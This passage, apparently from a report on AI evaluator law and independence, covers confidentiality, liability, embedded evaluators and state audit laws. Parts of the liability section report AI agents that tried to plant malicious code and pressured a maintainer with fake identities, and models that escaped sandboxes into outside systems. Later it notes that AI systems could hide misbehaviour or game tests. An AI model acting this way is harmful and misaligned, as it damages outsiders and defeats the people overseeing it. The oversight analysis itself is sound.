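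Most of an evaluator's confidentiality obligations come from its agreements with developers. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". It warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal something, and new staff practise answering awkward questions. Much of this goes beyond what a contract would require, but it is prudent because METR could lose its access through one careless remark.

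Before anyone signs an agreement, counsel should make sure it allows the evaluator to disclose that the agreement exists, speak to its own lawyers and answer a regulator's questions. American and British law protect some whistleblowers regardless of their contracts, but those protections mainly cover individual workers.

Defamation law varies more between countries. In the United States, a well-known company generally has to prove that a critic knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In England, a company has to show serious financial loss, but the critic then has to prove a defence, such as that the statement was true or that publishing it was in the public interest. EU countries have their own defamation laws, though a 2024 directive calls for the early dismissal of clearly unfounded cross-border cases against public critics.

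Defending the same sentence could therefore cost far more in London than in San Francisco, enough to ruin the publisher. US courts won't enforce a foreign libel judgment unless it meets American free speech standards, so in a joint project the British partner carries most of the risk. Both partners should keep the evidence for every factual claim and give the company a chance to respond.

### Inside information

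Holding confidential test results became legally riskier when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. If an evaluator learns that a serious flaw will delay the release of a developer's next model, that is probably inside information, because investors would want to know it. Under US law, trading on such information in breach of a duty of confidence is fraud, and signing a confidentiality agreement creates such a duty. Tipping off a friend who then trades can also be illegal.

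The British and EU rules can apply to anyone who has inside information and ought to know that it is inside information, even if that person owes no one a duty. They apply only if the shares trade on a British or EU market, but many American shares also trade in Germany, so the rules may cover a European evaluator with inside information about a company listed in New York.

Trading rules for staff need to cover more than the developer's own shares. In 2024 a jury in San Francisco found a drug company executive liable for insider trading after he used confidential news about his own employer to buy options in a similar company. An evaluator who knew that a model was delayed might likewise profit by trading shares in a rival or a chip maker. METR also warns staff about public prediction markets on subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

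An evaluator should list the companies whose shares the team may not trade, record who has seen each draft, and release the report to everyone at once, without briefing donors early. METR's donors include people at the trading firm Jane Street, so showing them a draft as a courtesy could cause serious trouble. But insider trading law doesn't stop an evaluator from publishing bad news about a listed company. If a confidentiality agreement allows publication, a likely fall in the share price is no legal reason to withhold the finding.

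### Who is liable when a system under test harms outsiders?

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking test with internet access and without some of the developers' safety filters. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others affected. It found no resulting real-world harm.

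If the attack had succeeded, it would have been hard to classify under criminal law. British computer offences depend on what a person knew and intended. HSF Kramer, writing about a break-in by OpenAI's models that month, notes that one offence covers "causing an act to be done", which might include acts by an agent. But the firm doubts that this offence applies when the human operator didn't know the agent would attack an outsider's computer. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a possible gap in the law, because it is unclear whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should be a crime.

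Cohen and colleagues think US prosecutors would have a plausible case against a company that removed a model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. The offence they rely on, recklessly causing damage, also requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and AISI gave its agents internet access to download tools, not to attack anyone. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers, but the comparison is weak because Morris released his program on purpose to enter other people's machines. Prosecutors may still test the argument, because the president ordered the attorney general in June 2026 to prioritise computer crimes that involve AI.

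Negligence is a more likely basis for a claim. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent under English law if it couldn't reasonably have known about the flaw that let its models out. But the incident was so well publicised that a court may decide later ones were foreseeable.

OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July. A claimant could argue that AISI had been warned and should have paused its own tests. AISI could reply that its agents, unlike OpenAI's models, never escaped from a closed environment. The claimant would also need to show a loss that the court would compensate, and English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as a volunteer's wasted time.

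Other routes have their own difficulties:

- Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of contract the most immediate legal problem where an agent breaks a platform's rules, and GitHub confirmed that AISI's agents had done so. But the contract is with GitHub, so it may not help the maintainer.
- Employers are liable for many wrongs that their staff commit at work. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* reports the view of the law professor Gabriel Weil that this rule can't apply to AI models, because they aren't employees.
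- British product liability law doesn't cover software. New EU rules do, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only consumers can use them.
- English law makes people liable for some dangerous things that escape from their land, such as water from a reservoir. The UK Human Rights Blog post doubts that judges will extend this rule to AI.

AISI is also an imperfect guide for private evaluators because it is part of the British government. An American who sued it in a US court would have to overcome the immunity of foreign states. A nonprofit has no such immunity and could go bankrupt from the legal fees alone.

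Anyone harmed by a private evaluator's test would probably sue the developer too, and the contract between developer and evaluator would largely determine who ended up paying. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic said that a configuration error and a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left a test environment connected to the internet. The contract should therefore also name who controls network access, who monitors the test and can stop it, and who notifies victims.

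An evaluator can ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the evaluator's losses if someone sues. This makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer, so the indemnity should continue whatever the evaluator finds, and the evaluator should disclose it in the report. Insurance from an outside company is better if the evaluator can get it.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests, and it was ready to resume most of the paused tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other evaluators aren't legally required to take these steps, but a private evaluator that ignored them and then caused similar harm would struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care.

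### A joint biosecurity evaluation

Suppose a nonprofit in California and a charity in London want to test whether an unreleased model helps people with basic laboratory training to plan dangerous work. Forty volunteers in London will answer written questions, half of them with the model's help. Nobody will do any laboratory work. The model runs on the developer's servers in Virginia, and one of the researchers in California is an Indian citizen on a work visa.

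In the first week, the team answers "yes" to five of the seven screening questions. The test involves biological weapons and personal data, a confidentiality agreement covers it, and the report will assess a named, publicly traded company. The team doesn't expect the model to produce anything illegal to possess. It decides to run the model without internet access, which removes most of the risk to outsiders' computers at no cost.

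The Californian lawyer brings in an export specialist. The questions are exempt because they come from published papers, but the model's answers might include controlled information. Showing such answers to the volunteers would be an export to the UK, and showing them to the Indian researcher would be one to India. The lawyer applies for a licence for the London sessions, and the team writes its questions while it waits. The Indian researcher analyses only the scores.

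The British lawyer deals with the volunteers' data. Each volunteer gets a number, the list of names stays in London, and only scores go to California. An ethics committee reviews the study. The law may not require an ethics review for every study of this kind, but it is prudent when volunteers will see hazardous material.

Meanwhile, the developer's draft contract would let the developer stop publication. Both lawyers object, and the Californian lawyer adds that the team could lose the US research exemption if it accepts the clause. The developer agrees to take 14 days to identify confidential information instead. In week nine the licence arrives, the two heads of research sign a short record of the plan, and the test begins. If a specialist judges an answer dangerous, the session stops and the answer goes into restricted storage.

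In week 12 the developer supplies a newer version of the model that can search the web. This changes the answer to the first screening question, so the lawyers look at the plan again. The team has the search tool turned off and records the change.

The lawyers then review the draft report and give a reason for each objection.

| Passage | Counsel's advice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed answer about one laboratory method | The law may restrict it | Withhold it and describe how useful it was |
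| Volunteers' comments, with job titles | The law protects personal data | Publish a summary that identifies nobody |
| The planned release date | The contract makes it confidential | Withhold it until the release |
| "Safeguards failed in nine of 20 sessions" | Lawful, though the developer may complain | Publish it with the scores |
| A comparison with a rival's public model | Lawful, though the rival may complain | Check the figures and publish it |

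The team also asks outside biologists and a government contact whether anything else is too dangerous to publish. SecureBio similarly consults people from academia, civil society and government, and states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. The joint report includes the same statement. It comes out after the US stock market closes, and no donor sees it early.

If the lawyers charged for 60 hours at $600 an hour, the review would cost $36,000, or 6 per cent of a $600,000 project. Reviews for later projects with the same developer would cost less, because the lawyers could reuse much of the contract and the advice.

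### How reviews go wrong

Even a small evaluator needs independent legal advice, because the developer's lawyers have a duty to the developer. They can confirm what the developer permits, but they have no reason to warn the evaluator that an indemnity is too narrow or a confidentiality clause too broad. The developer could also use what the evaluator tells them against it in a later dispute. An evaluator that can't afford its own lawyer could use its fiscal sponsor's, look for free advice or share a lawyer with other evaluators. It should also check that the lawyer's firm doesn't work for the developer, since large firms often have AI companies as clients.

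Organisations also ask for advice too late. A lawyer who first hears of a project when the report is ready can delete a sentence but can't undo an illegal export or a signed contract. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI for the FrontierMath benchmark shows the harm this can cause. A lawyer reviewing the draft contract could have asked for an exception to its secrecy terms for the contributing mathematicians.

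Excessive caution can do harm too. Epoch AI told many of the mathematicians even less than the contract allowed. Lawyers can make an organisation too cautious, because clients are more likely to blame them for a lawsuit than for a finding that was never published.

METR's confidentiality policy shows how hard it is to decide which comments about developers to restrict. It tells staff to base such comments only on public information and, outside official communications, to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer is close to being able to do a particular task. This is sensible, because listeners might assume that staff were hinting at something they had seen in confidence. The policy does allow specific criticisms, for instance that a developer's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. A vaguer rule against "sensitive" comments could easily have prevented those too.

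An evaluator can guard against this by requiring anyone who wants to cut a finding to name the law, contract clause or specific harm that justifies the cut. If they can't, the finding stays in. The lead author should be able to appeal cuts to the board, and the published report should give the number of passages withheld for each kind of reason.

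## Separation from the company at each stage of work

An evaluator that obeys every law can still be too close to the company it assesses. The distance it needs depends mostly on how much readers have to take on trust. They have to take little on trust in an experiment on a public model but a lot in confidential interviews with a developer's staff, so the interviews require more distance.

### Five stages

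The table lists a suggested separation standard for each stage of work. An asterisk marks a rule from AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators use. A dagger marks a condition from a non-binding open letter of September 2026. Unmarked entries are inferences from the evidence on money, access and staff ties.

| | Joint research | Testing before release | Review of a risk report | Embedded evaluation | Incident investigation |
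|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Each side pays its own costs | No financial control by the developer* | Cost recovery at most | Secure even after harsh findings† | None from the company |
| Staff ties | Disclosed | Current jobs with the developer or its rivals disclosed* | Nobody who did or supervised the work | No shares in a developer and no job talks | No recent employees, and nobody who tested the system |
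| Control of method | Shared | Evaluator picks the tests | Evaluator picks the questions | Evaluator's choice, without retaliation† | Evaluator sets the scope |
| Access | Whatever the study needs | The version due for release | The full report and its evidence | Same as senior risk staff† | Original logs and everyone involved |
| Redaction | Either side's secrets | Confidential details only | The same, with each cut described | Limited grounds and a time limit† | Limited grounds and a time limit† |
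| Publication | Joint paper | By the release date | Alongside the company's report | Findings and evidence† | By a date fixed at the start |

In joint research, the company and the outside group design a study together and both put their names to it. Usually they need only disclose the tie. The risk is that people later mistake the study for a verdict on the company's safety, as some did with METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. The agreement should state what kind of work it covers, and neither side should later call it an audit.

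According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), its members' own teams usually assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release and then test whether its safeguards work. Outsiders can help at either step by confirming the company's results, adding a method of their own or supplying expertise that the company lacks. An evaluator that only confirms results can find a wrong score but not a badly chosen test, because the company chose the tests, so the evaluator should pick at least some of them itself. It also needs a guaranteed number of days with the model, since a company close to a launch has a strong incentive to hurry.

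When an evaluator reviews a risk report, the company has already decided how to frame the argument. METR (2026) found a good way to show how discussions with the company affected its review of the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the section, so it published its original review and an updated one that covered the planned changes, with an appendix on the differences. It also promised another update if the final wording materially affected its opinion. If METR had published only the last version, readers couldn't have told whether it had changed its mind or why.

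An incident investigation needs the most distance from the company, which may face lawsuits over the findings. The evaluator may also have a conflict if it tested the system earlier and missed the fault, which auditors call a self-review threat. An organisation that tested the model should give evidence to the investigators but shouldn't take part in the investigation. The same applies to accidents in an evaluator's own tests, such as AISI's hacking tests of July 2026, for which AISI wrote the incident report itself.

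Investigators also depend heavily on the company's records. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI systems' actions, treating them as critical security infrastructure. Investigators should ask for unaltered copies of the logs on the first day.

### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to use it.

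Section 2.2 requires the evaluator to be able to state that the company whose system it tests (the "system provider") exercised no organisational or financial control over it. An evaluator would clearly fail this requirement if the company owned it or appointed its board. The wording leaves unclear whether an evaluator that gets a fifth of its income from the company would also fail, because a big client can have a lot of influence without having control.

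Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose clearly any potential conflict of interest relevant to the evaluation. Besides the items on competitors' stakes and current jobs described earlier, it covers direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Disclosure isn't enough when evaluators themselves hold shares in the company. They should stay off the assessment, as Apollo Research requires of its staff.

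Bak-Coleman has two further objections. The first is that AEF-1, like any declaration form, can't remove an evaluator's reason to be gentle with a company it hopes will invite it back. The second is that AEF-1 doesn't make evaluators disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could complete the checklist truthfully even if half its budget came from the sale of Anthropic shares.

He also complains that the Forum ignored decades of research on conflicts of interest. The medical journal editors' policy, by comparison, is about a page long. His criticism of the checklist is fair, but the general duty to disclose in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover a pending job offer, and METR did disclose that one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic. A specific question would still be better, because busy people answer only the questions on the form.

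### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

After several heads of AI companies called for embedded evaluators in September 2026, the Forum published an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. The evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them. They accept no reward that depends on their findings.
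2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. The evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
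4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. The evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The company can make exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

More than 100 people signed at first, and Transluce later counted more than 200. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI, whose organisations may want this kind of work. All signed in a personal capacity. Their interest is no reason to reject the conditions, because most of them would make the work harder to sell to a company.

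The word "significant" in the first condition leaves room for argument about how much other business is too much. The third condition has a bigger gap, because "intellectual property" could cover almost anything a developer knows about training its models, so a company could satisfy it and still remove most of the evidence. The fourth would probably cost the most to meet, because somebody has to pay an evaluator after the company it criticised has stopped cooperating.

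The letter describes embedding as a supplement to public transparency and wider access for researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Editorial control does little to prevent such neglect if every embedded team studies the same few dangers.

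### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, does well on funding and editorial control, since the four developers neither paid for it nor had a right to approve it. However, each developer had to approve the release of its own non-public information. This is less dangerous than a veto over the report's conclusions, but a conclusion is much less persuasive when readers can't see the evidence for it.

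The option for companies to withdraw without public disclosure is harder to defend. If six companies joined such an exercise and two withdrew after learning the evaluator's findings, the report would cover only the four with the least damaging findings, and readers would think only those four had taken part. Nothing suggests that any company used this option in METR's pilot, but the option is designed to leave no public trace.

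METR had a practical reason to let companies withdraw, since few companies had much experience of this kind of assessment and some might otherwise have refused to start. That justification gets weaker with each round, and METR has now piloted risk assessments with five developers, including Amazon. In future rounds it could let companies withdraw without giving a reason, but publish how many started and how many finished.

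### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its largest embedded project so far, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for analysing data.

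*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, headcount, computing used for training, and the performance of released and unreleased models. The project took about 27 person-weeks, which is small for a company with more than 5,000 employees.

On 15 October, nine weeks after the project began, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Lorica notes, however, that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The letter's fifth condition is access equal to a senior risk assessor's, which would probably include both.

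METR's main finding, published in November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

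Readers can see how uncertain these numbers are, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions.

METR could at least disclose whether any finding depended significantly on missing information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

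METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. This makes the redactions a more serious problem. If a document clearly proved the point, most readers would accept an honest evaluator's summary of it. When the evidence is ambiguous, readers need to know whether other experts would interpret it the same way, but other experts can't see it.

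### An unwelcome finding that Anthropic let through

Closer access also let METR check what the company had told the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR had read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

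The difference mattered because Anthropic also had to judge in its report whether AI research was speeding up enough to cross an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

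Someone who read only the public report could not have made this criticism. It is the best evidence so far that an embedded evaluator can find and publish something awkward for the company. It is weaker evidence that the contract protects evaluators, because the private wording was non-public information and Anthropic apparently could have redacted it. METR was able to publish it because Anthropic chose not to object, and a company under more pressure might object.

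The arrangement meets the letter's conditions on money and on disclosing the terms. It falls short of those on access and redaction, because Anthropic could redact anything non-public, while the letter allows redaction only on listed grounds. The evaluator's talks with Anthropic about a job were another weakness.

### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators too. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing whether they pursue the goals their developers intended and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

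Accenture is also Anthropic's commercial partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. This is very hard to reconcile with the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. If Accenture reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a product that its consultants recommend to clients.

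Accenture would probably pass a test of financial dependence. Even if Anthropic's whole $1bn went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200m a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70bn, well below the accountants' limit of 15 per cent. But Faculty is much smaller, and $200m a year could easily be most of its income. The right test here is how far a single office or partner depends on a client, which firms should also consider under the accountants' code.

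Accenture could reduce the problem by paying Faculty's evaluators from a budget that doesn't depend on sales to Anthropic, keeping its Claude sales team away from their reports, and publishing the total it earns from Anthropic. None of these steps would meet the requirements in the letter. A critical Accenture report deserves more weight than a reassuring one, because the commercial partnership gives Accenture a reason to judge Anthropic leniently.

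### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments in November 2026. The assessors include Apollo Research and Goodfire. Using several organisations partly meets the letter's second condition, but it helps readers only if the assessors can publish their disagreements.

If Apollo Research's six staff work full-time for all four months of their pilot, they will do about four times as much work as METR did at Anthropic, and on a narrower question. Apollo wants embedded evaluators to test specific safety claims that the developer makes and to publish the results. This forces a company to commit to a claim before it knows the result. A company may decline to make a claim it expects to be falsified, so evaluators should also publish the claims they asked for that the company declined to make.

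The two conflicts described earlier arise from Apollo's monitoring product and Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. Apollo may breach the letter's rule on other business, depending on whether OpenAI buys the product. Goodfire's case shows why an assessor's independence from the company under test is not enough, because Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, may own part of Goodfire. The letter covers this case better than AEF-1 does because it bars ownership by frontier developers in general. However, a small minority stake probably doesn't amount to ownership of the whole organisation, so Goodfire could argue that it complies.

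After the four-month pilot, OpenAI can also choose whom to keep. Apollo will write its reports without knowing whether it will be invited back, the problem that Bak-Coleman says no checklist can solve. OpenAI could help by deciding on a second phase before it sees the first report.

### Why companies want confidentiality, and why they pay

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic presents embedded evaluators as the solution, because they can see this information and report their evidence and conclusions to the public.

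Developers can also reasonably worry about an evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that earlier that year attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. Losing such a key is minor, but an unreleased model's training details would be far more valuable to a thief.

It is harder to judge Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, which is that the evidence could speed up its competitors. Many people in AI safety agree that publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. But withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular cut. A government institute could read the unredacted report and state publicly whether the cuts were reasonable, without having to reveal any of the evidence.

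Company auditing is a respectable precedent for publishing conclusions without all the evidence. Auditors read confidential records and then publish a short opinion, which investors find useful. Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Cotra explains that the auditing approach doesn't yet transfer well to AI, because methods aren't settled and it is hard to tell whether good test results show a safe model or one that learned in training to game the test. An auditor's opinion is informative because accounting standards define what "fairly presented" requires. Until AI has similar standards, researchers need to see evidence to develop them.

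The main argument for letting companies pay evaluators is scale. METR, which relies on donors, placed two and a half people at Anthropic. A large consulting firm could send dozens, but not for free. It also seems fair that companies that create the risk should bear the cost of checking it. But an evaluator that hopes to be hired again may still be lenient with its client, and Stanciuc reported that Anthropic itself would prefer pooled or government funding. Until such a system exists, company money is easiest to justify for routine tests that another evaluator can repeat, and hardest to justify for incident investigations.

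### Does closeness breed sympathy?

People who work beside a company's staff may come to see its problems from the company's side, even without bribes or friendships. They hear the reasons for each decision, eat lunch with the people who made it, and learn the company's vocabulary. They also come to rely on favours, such as a quick answer from a busy engineer.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, and banking provides some relevant evidence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. He reported that they had been too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that it took only three weeks on the job to see this happen. This was an internal review based on interviews, not an experiment.

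METR criticised Anthropic in its review of the August risk report after spending eleven weeks inside the company, so working inside a company does not always stop an evaluator from criticising it. But eleven weeks is a short time, and embedded evaluation is too new for anyone to know how a team would behave after two years. Staying outside also has a drawback, since an outside evaluator would never have seen that the private report differed from the public one.

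A safety organisation can divide the work so that some staff collect evidence inside the company, while colleagues who have never worked there review the draft and can insist on a harsher conclusion. The inside team can also write down, before it starts, which findings would make it conclude that the risk was unacceptable. Otherwise people tend to adjust their idea of what is alarming to fit what they find. US bank regulators usually let the head of an examination team stay at one large bank for no more than about five years. Two years would be a sensible maximum for an AI evaluator, because the teams are smaller and the companies change faster.

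### Contract terms to insist on

Evaluators have more bargaining power than they may think. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and very few organisations can do the work. A good contract would include these terms:

1. The evaluator chooses its questions and methods. If the company refuses access to a system, document or employee, the evaluator may publish the request and the refusal.
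2. The evaluator can interview staff without a manager or company lawyer in the room, and the company won't ask what they said.
3. The company may cut information only on grounds that the contract lists. It must name the ground for each cut within 14 days of receiving the draft, after which the evaluator may publish. Embarrassment is never a ground, and "commercially sensitive" means that a competitor could use the information to build or sell a better model.
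4. The evaluator may describe the subject of each cut and how much its conclusions depend on the missing evidence. If the cuts would make a conclusion misleading, it may withdraw the conclusion and say so publicly.
5. A government institute or second evaluator receives the unredacted report and may publish an opinion on the cuts.
6. Either side may end the work early, but not secretly. The evaluator may announce when it stopped and publish what it had found by then, subject to the same rules on redaction.
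7. Access lasts for a fixed period that covers at least two reports. Any money for that period goes into an account that the company can't touch, so a harsh first report doesn't endanger the second.
8. The evaluator can take an urgent concern straight to the company's board, and to a regulator if the board doesn't act.
9. The company won't sue over findings made in good faith or close accounts that the evaluator uses for other research.
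10. The company doesn't quote or summarise the findings before the evaluator has published them.

A small evaluator is unlikely to get the company to agree to all ten. It should give up the fifth before the fourth, because readers who know what is missing can at least discount the conclusions. It should turn down the work if the company won't let it disclose that the report was redacted, because a report with hidden cuts looks complete and is worse for readers than no report.

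### Signs that separation has failed

One warning sign visible to outsiders is that reports repeatedly come out weeks after the launches they were supposed to inform, which may mean the company controls the schedule. Another is that the company praises the evaluator in its marketing but never mentions a recommendation it rejected. Readers can also compare the terms from one report to the next. If an evaluator used to list the requests that the company refused and then stops, it may have gained better access or stopped making such requests.

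Agreement with the company is, by itself, weak evidence that an evaluator lacks independence, because a careful company may deserve a series of good reports. Agreement becomes suspicious if the evaluator never disagrees with the company, even on minor points of method, or if the evaluator consistently judges the company's rivals more harshly for the same behaviour.

People inside the evaluator will usually notice trouble before outsiders do. They might see a colleague soften a sentence before the company has asked, or drop a question because it would "use up goodwill". They might find that the company's staff knew the conclusions before the evaluator's own board did. The evaluator can check for this by keeping every draft and having someone from outside the project compare the first with the last. New evidence or a corrected error should explain each conclusion that became milder.

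An evaluator that finds such changes and no good explanation for them should publish a correction and replace the team. If the company's terms caused the problem and the company won't change them, the evaluator can continue the work as joint research, labelled as such, and leave the independent assessment to someone else.

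## Independence rules in law and payment through a common fund

Until 2026, an evaluator's independence depended almost entirely on its own policies and on the agreements it could get developers to sign. Several US states have now passed laws about who may assess AI systems, and Congress is considering more. Illinois and California let a developer choose its evaluator and pay it directly. Some researchers want developers to pay instead into a pooled fund, which a body outside the developers' control would use to hire evaluators.

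### Compulsory audits in Illinois

California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit rule to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

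Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From January 2028, an auditor must check every year whether the developer has followed its framework and the act's rules on publishing safety information. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

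The developer picks the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few specialists.

The act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so the scope of the ban will depend largely on how the state's attorney general and the courts interpret the term.

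The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may limit note-taking. The developer must publish a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions. State officials also receive a redacted copy, which makes it hard for them to tell whether the redactions are justified.

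A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1m, or $3m for a repeat offence. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1m is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### California's designated and registered auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO.

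The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed or its affiliates" and whether financial relationships affect the applicant's judgment. An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the results. It must report changes in its funding that are relevant to its independence every year, and the agency can suspend or remove it.

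The words "operational dependence" could count against an evaluator that relies on a developer's free tokens for its daily work. But the agency is only required to consider this criterion, so it could still designate such an evaluator.

An earlier draft of the law would have made IVOs more powerful and probably less independent. As CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows, private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

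From January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells a "covered" AI audit in California to register with the same agency. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a voluntary test of whether a model can help hackers may not be covered.

AB 1405 has the broadest independence rule of these laws. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must turn down an audit if it has any "interest or relationship", financial or otherwise, that could reasonably be thought to compromise its independence. Auditors also can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while auditing it.

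Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. Neither waiting period appears in the digest of the final law, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job at a company within days of finishing its audit.

### Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a trial scheme in which the state picks up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies take part voluntarily. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so it would benefit from a lenient assessor. But the state's selection of IVOs limits the company's choice of assessor.

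An Ohio bill would set a stricter test of independence. The state's attorney general would license only IVOs that are independent of the AI industry, and could revoke the licence of any IVO that lost that independence.

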